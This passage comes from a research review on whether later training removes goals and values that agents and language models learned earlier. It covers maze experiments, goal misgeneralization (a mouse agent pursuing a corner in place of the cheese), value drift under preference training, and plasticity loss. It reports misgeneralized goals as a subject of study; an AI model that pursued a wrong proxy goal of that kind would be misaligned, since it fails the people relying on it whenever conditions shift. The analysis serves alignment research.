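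Some features were easier to learn than others. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, from one random starting point, so results for a single agent are less reliable than the averages.

### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young explain these results with a model that gives each colour and shape its own value. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its two features, and when it is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

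e^v/(1 + e^v)

Training moves the feature values along the gradient until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. The target is finite because the agents don't succeed every time. In the version fitted to all the data, the target is about 1.43, which corresponds to a success rate of 81 percent.

For a simple example, suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at 0 and the target is 1. An agent trained on a red cross divides the required value equally, so red and cross each get 0.5. Different sequences of goals then give these results:

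| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because the agent learned to value red in the first stage. Training adds only the remaining 0.5, split evenly between red and cross, so crosses end up with half the value they would have had without the earlier training. The old goal, a red diamond, is now worth 1.25, while the new goal, the red cross, is worth 1. If both were in the same maze, the agent would choose the old one about 56 percent of the time.

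Brown and Young describe this process as repeated projection. The combinations of feature values that give the red cross a value of 1 form a flat surface, and training moves the agent from its current values to the nearest point on that surface. The nearest point depends on where the agent started, so the agent's history matters. In the second row, blue and diamond stay at 0.5 because changing them would not bring the agent closer to the surface.

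In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another. With the fitted parameters, for each unit of value a red cross gains, a blue diamond loses about 0.08 and a red diamond gains about 0.29. Training on an unrelated goal therefore slightly reduces the value of the old goal, even when the old goal does no harm.

The model predicts the agents' choices fairly well, with an average error of 0.151 on Brown and Young's measure, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that uses only the last goal has an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage matters. But a version that uses both goals and ignores their order does nearly as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153. The order of the goals does affect choices, but it accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents.

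Keeping their old goals didn't reduce these agents' reward. The second-stage maze contained a red cross and no blue diamond, so a preference for blue diamonds never misdirected the agent, and the gradient had no term that weakened it. The result is like Carlsmith's example of a model whose goal is gold things in general and which trains only with gold coins. It shows that further training doesn't automatically remove old goals, but leaves open what happens to a goal that slightly reduces reward.

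### What if the old object is still in the maze?

Brown and Young also trained agents in mazes with a second object, called a distractor, that gave no reward. Going to the distractor first wasted steps, so if the distractor was the old goal, training could be expected to weaken the agent's preference for it.

In their model, when a distractor is present, the gradient raises the values of the goal's features and lowers the values of the distractor's features. The decrease is proportional to the probability of choosing the goal times the probability of choosing the distractor, so it is small when the agent seldom goes to the distractor, much as ordinary policy gradients are small for actions that an agent seldom takes.

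Suppose the agent in the simplified model trains first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, with a blue diamond also present in every second-stage maze. When training settles, the blue diamond's value has fallen from 1 to about 0, and the red cross's value has reached about 1.7. If the second-stage mazes had contained no blue diamond, its value would have stayed at 1. This calculation extends their model and suggests that agents would largely lose an old goal if it kept interfering with the new one.

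The experimental evidence on earlier-learned goals is indirect. Brown and Young based their analysis of persistence on the 108 agents trained without distractors. They also tested whether a model fitted only to agents without distractors could predict the choices of agents trained with them, and its error was 0.154, almost the same as before. This supports the idea that training lowers the value of distractors in general, but it doesn't measure how much of an old goal survives when that goal is the distractor.

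Even that measurement would not necessarily test second-order losses. A five-step detour loses 0.5, half the reward for reaching the goal, and an agent that stayed at the old object for a whole episode would lose 20. To make the loss small, an experimenter could put the old object in only a few mazes, or place it almost on the way to the new one.

### A wrong goal that rarely loses reward

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies goals that lose reward only in rare situations. In its example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that just goes to that corner nearly always succeeds.

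Suppose the total reward in a maze is always between 0 and 1, and going to the corner is wrong in a fraction α of the training mazes. The corner-seeking mouse can't lose more than 1 in any of those mazes, and it loses nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops anywhere within ε of the best possible reward could stop with the corner-seeking mouse.

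The loss can be much larger after training. For example, the cheese might be outside the corner in 0.5 percent of training mazes but 90 percent of later ones. If going to the corner loses more than 0.8 in each of those mazes, the average loss rises from at most 0.005 in training to more than 0.72 afterwards.

The agent's loss here is small, but it is proportional to how often the cheese is elsewhere, so it is not second order. The theorem also shows only that a nearly optimal agent could have the wrong goal. Whether training stops at such an agent depends on the training method. Gradient training would keep correcting the mouse, though slowly, as long as mazes with the cheese elsewhere came up and the mouse sometimes tried the better route.

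Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained on a fixed random mix of mazes learned the wrong goal. They also tried methods in which a second program looks for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and trains it on those. A corner-seeking mouse would then get many mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so its mistake would lose it more reward. Agents trained this way learned the wrong goal less often, although the methods did not always work.

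These agents were trained in a single stage, so they did not learn the wrong goal in an earlier one. The experiments are therefore evidence about how training affects a goal that rarely makes the agent lose reward, and less direct evidence about outdated valuations.

### Do language models keep the values they learn first?

Developers usually train a language model in several stages after it has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages.

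The researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent. This method measures the opinions a model expresses, which may differ from what it would pursue as an agent.

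Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. Fine-tuning one 3-billion-parameter model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9 percent of training. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written examples that mostly took supportive positions, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points but hardly changed the share of neutral ones.

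Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference training. PPO trains a reward model on the preferences and penalises the language model for moving away from its earlier self. DPO learns directly from the pairs, measuring changes relative to the earlier model. SimPO also learns from the pairs, but makes no such comparison. With a popular set of preferences called UltraFeedback, the share of supportive answers changed as follows, in percentage points:

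| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is fair for some but understates others. A rise of 27 points isn't far from the 38 points that they treat as a strong effect of supervised fine-tuning. DPO also moved some answers from neutral to opposed, which the table doesn't show.

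They explain the general stability by the small "value gap" in the data. The preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style, such as tone or length, so preference training did little to reward a change of opinion. The models' opinions therefore persisted where keeping them lost little or no reward. Nobody measured how much reward a given opinion lost, so the experiment can't show whether the loss was zero or just very small.

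To test the explanation, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. In one version of the data the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. The results for a 3-billion-parameter model on immigration varied by method:

- PPO left the share of supportive answers almost unchanged in both versions.
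- DPO raised it by 53 points when the data favoured support. When the data favoured opposition, the model moved part of the way but didn't make opposition its main position.
- SimPO raised it by 15 points when the data favoured support.

The DPO result shows that a wide value gap can change opinions that persist through ordinary preference training. Under PPO, the old opinions persisted despite the wide gap, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty for moving away from the old model. When they weakened the penalty, the opinions changed more. SimPO stops training the model toward the preferred answer once that answer is ahead by a set margin, so its objective allows some remaining preference for the other answer.

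This experiment comes fairly close to varying how much is lost by keeping an old value, but it compares only a small gap with a wide one, so it can't show how large the gap has to be before an old opinion changes. The two sets of data also differed in more than the size of the gap, because a language model wrote all the answers in the wide-gap pairs.

In an informal 2026 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar stability in much larger models. They applied supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained. On tests of refusals, cheating and responses to moral dilemmas, the resulting models behaved much like the released ones, which had undergone further training such as reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and cautioned that it might not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini.

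The comparison doesn't show why the later stages changed so little. They may have provided almost no incentive to behave differently on these tests, or they may have favoured changes that a penalty or a short training run prevented. We can't count the result as evidence of near-rationality without knowing how much reward the models lost by keeping the earlier behaviour.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close to the old model

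Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to preserve much of what a model did before. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions, software tool use and a robot task. They used the same prompts for both methods, then tested unrelated skills that the models already had. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss of old skills, while supervised fine-tuning typically caused much larger losses for the same improvement.

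How much a model forgot depended closely on how far its answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. This distance accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images and 71 percent in the language models. Changes in the parameters predicted forgetting less well. Some models forgot little despite large changes, while others forgot a lot despite small ones, which supports the earlier caution about treating unchanged parameters as evidence of unchanged values.

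Reinforcement learning can preserve a model's earlier preferences because it trains the model on its own attempts. Suppose a model gives answer A 70 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 10 percent, and that B and C are both correct. If training keeps only the correct attempts, the model moves towards giving B two thirds of the time and C one third, so it still prefers B to C by two to one. Example answers written by someone else might all be C, and fine-tuning on those would erase that preference without making the model any more accurate than reinforcement learning would.

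Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards of either 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting one. This resembles Brown and Young's projection, in which the agent moves to the nearest set of values that meets the new target.

Under the theorem, old preferences survive only between answers that earn the same reward. If B failed slightly more often than C, a model that still preferred B would not be fully successful, and the theorem would rule it out as an end point of training. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a preference with a small loss would survive. It also assumes that training runs to completion, but a small loss may take longer to correct than developers are willing to train.

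The experiments confirm that the source of the answers matters more than learning from mistakes. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like ordinary reinforcement learning, while one that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original model's own choices. Fine-tuning on these labels preserved even more of its earlier learning than reinforcement learning did.

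They measured skills rather than values, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A model might retain its knowledge of history and still change what it pursues, so applying their result to instrumental values is an inference.

### Agents that can't learn fast enough

Some old behaviour survives even though it loses a good deal of reward, because the agent has become worse at learning. In 2021, Igl and colleagues reported that the shifting data an agent sees early in reinforcement learning can do lasting harm to how well it generalises. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin and colleagues found that agents can give too much weight to their earliest experience and learn too little from what comes later. Periodically resetting part of the network improved performance, so the later rewards must have been worth learning from, and the state of the network had kept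 the agent from learning from them.

Researchers have since studied this as loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to adapt to new data. Brown and Young cite several possible contributors, including units that stop responding and easily learned features that crowd out others. They consider their results on persistence and blocking consistent with this work. However, many of their agents did worse when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, so those agents could evidently still learn. The projection model also produces both persistence and blocking without assuming a loss of learning ability.

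An agent's behavior can also stop it from learning. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes agents trained with altered rewards meant to imitate psychiatric disorders. Learned avoidance tended to remain after the researchers removed the alterations, even though they had not built in any special memory for bad experiences. They point instead to missing information, since an agent that always avoids a place doesn't find out that it has become safe. The agent may lose a lot of reward this way, so the persistence of avoidance isn't evidence that agents tolerate small losses.

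Earlier training can speed up later learning, depending on what that training was like. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares copies of two small language models that played button games. Rewards depended on the model's answers for some copies but not for others. The copies whose answers had affected their rewards learned a later task faster, while the others learned about as fast as copies with no previous reward training. The experiment measured learning speed, not whether the models kept old goals.

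### When later training removes the old behaviour

Further training can quickly remove an old behaviour if keeping it loses the agent a lot of reward and the agent can still learn. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agents first learn in an environment where people reward good conduct, and then move to one that rewards only task completion. Following the rule when it conflicts with the task now earns nothing, so the experiment tests a case where keeping the old behaviour loses a lot of reward.

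In their mathematical model, the agent keeps a count of how often each kind of action has earned a reward in each situation. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for each and then sees conduct rewarded 100 times. It chooses the task action with probability 1/102, or about 1 percent. After k further experiences in which only the task earns a reward, that probability is

(1 + k)/(102 + k)

It takes 100 task-only experiences for the task action to become as likely as good conduct, but the agent breaks the rule more often well before then. After ten, the probability that it breaks the rule is already almost 10 percent. If the agent had first seen conduct rewarded 1,000 times, it would take 1,000 task-only experiences for the two actions to become equally likely. Longer early training therefore gives proportionally more protection against a complete reversal.

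This protection depends on the agent remembering everything. If it counts only its latest 20 experiences, ten task-only ones are enough to bring the two actions level, however long it trained on good conduct beforehand. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, which suggest that retaining earlier experience matters there too, but don't establish that deployed language models work the same way.

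Ordinary gradient training with a fixed learning rate is closer to the limited-memory case. In the one-parameter model, each step removes the same fraction of the distance to the new best value, however long the agent spent learning the old one. The early training protects the old behaviour only if developers keep mixing it into later training. In that case, they are still rewarding the old behaviour directly, so its survival has little to do with how small its loss is under the new reward.
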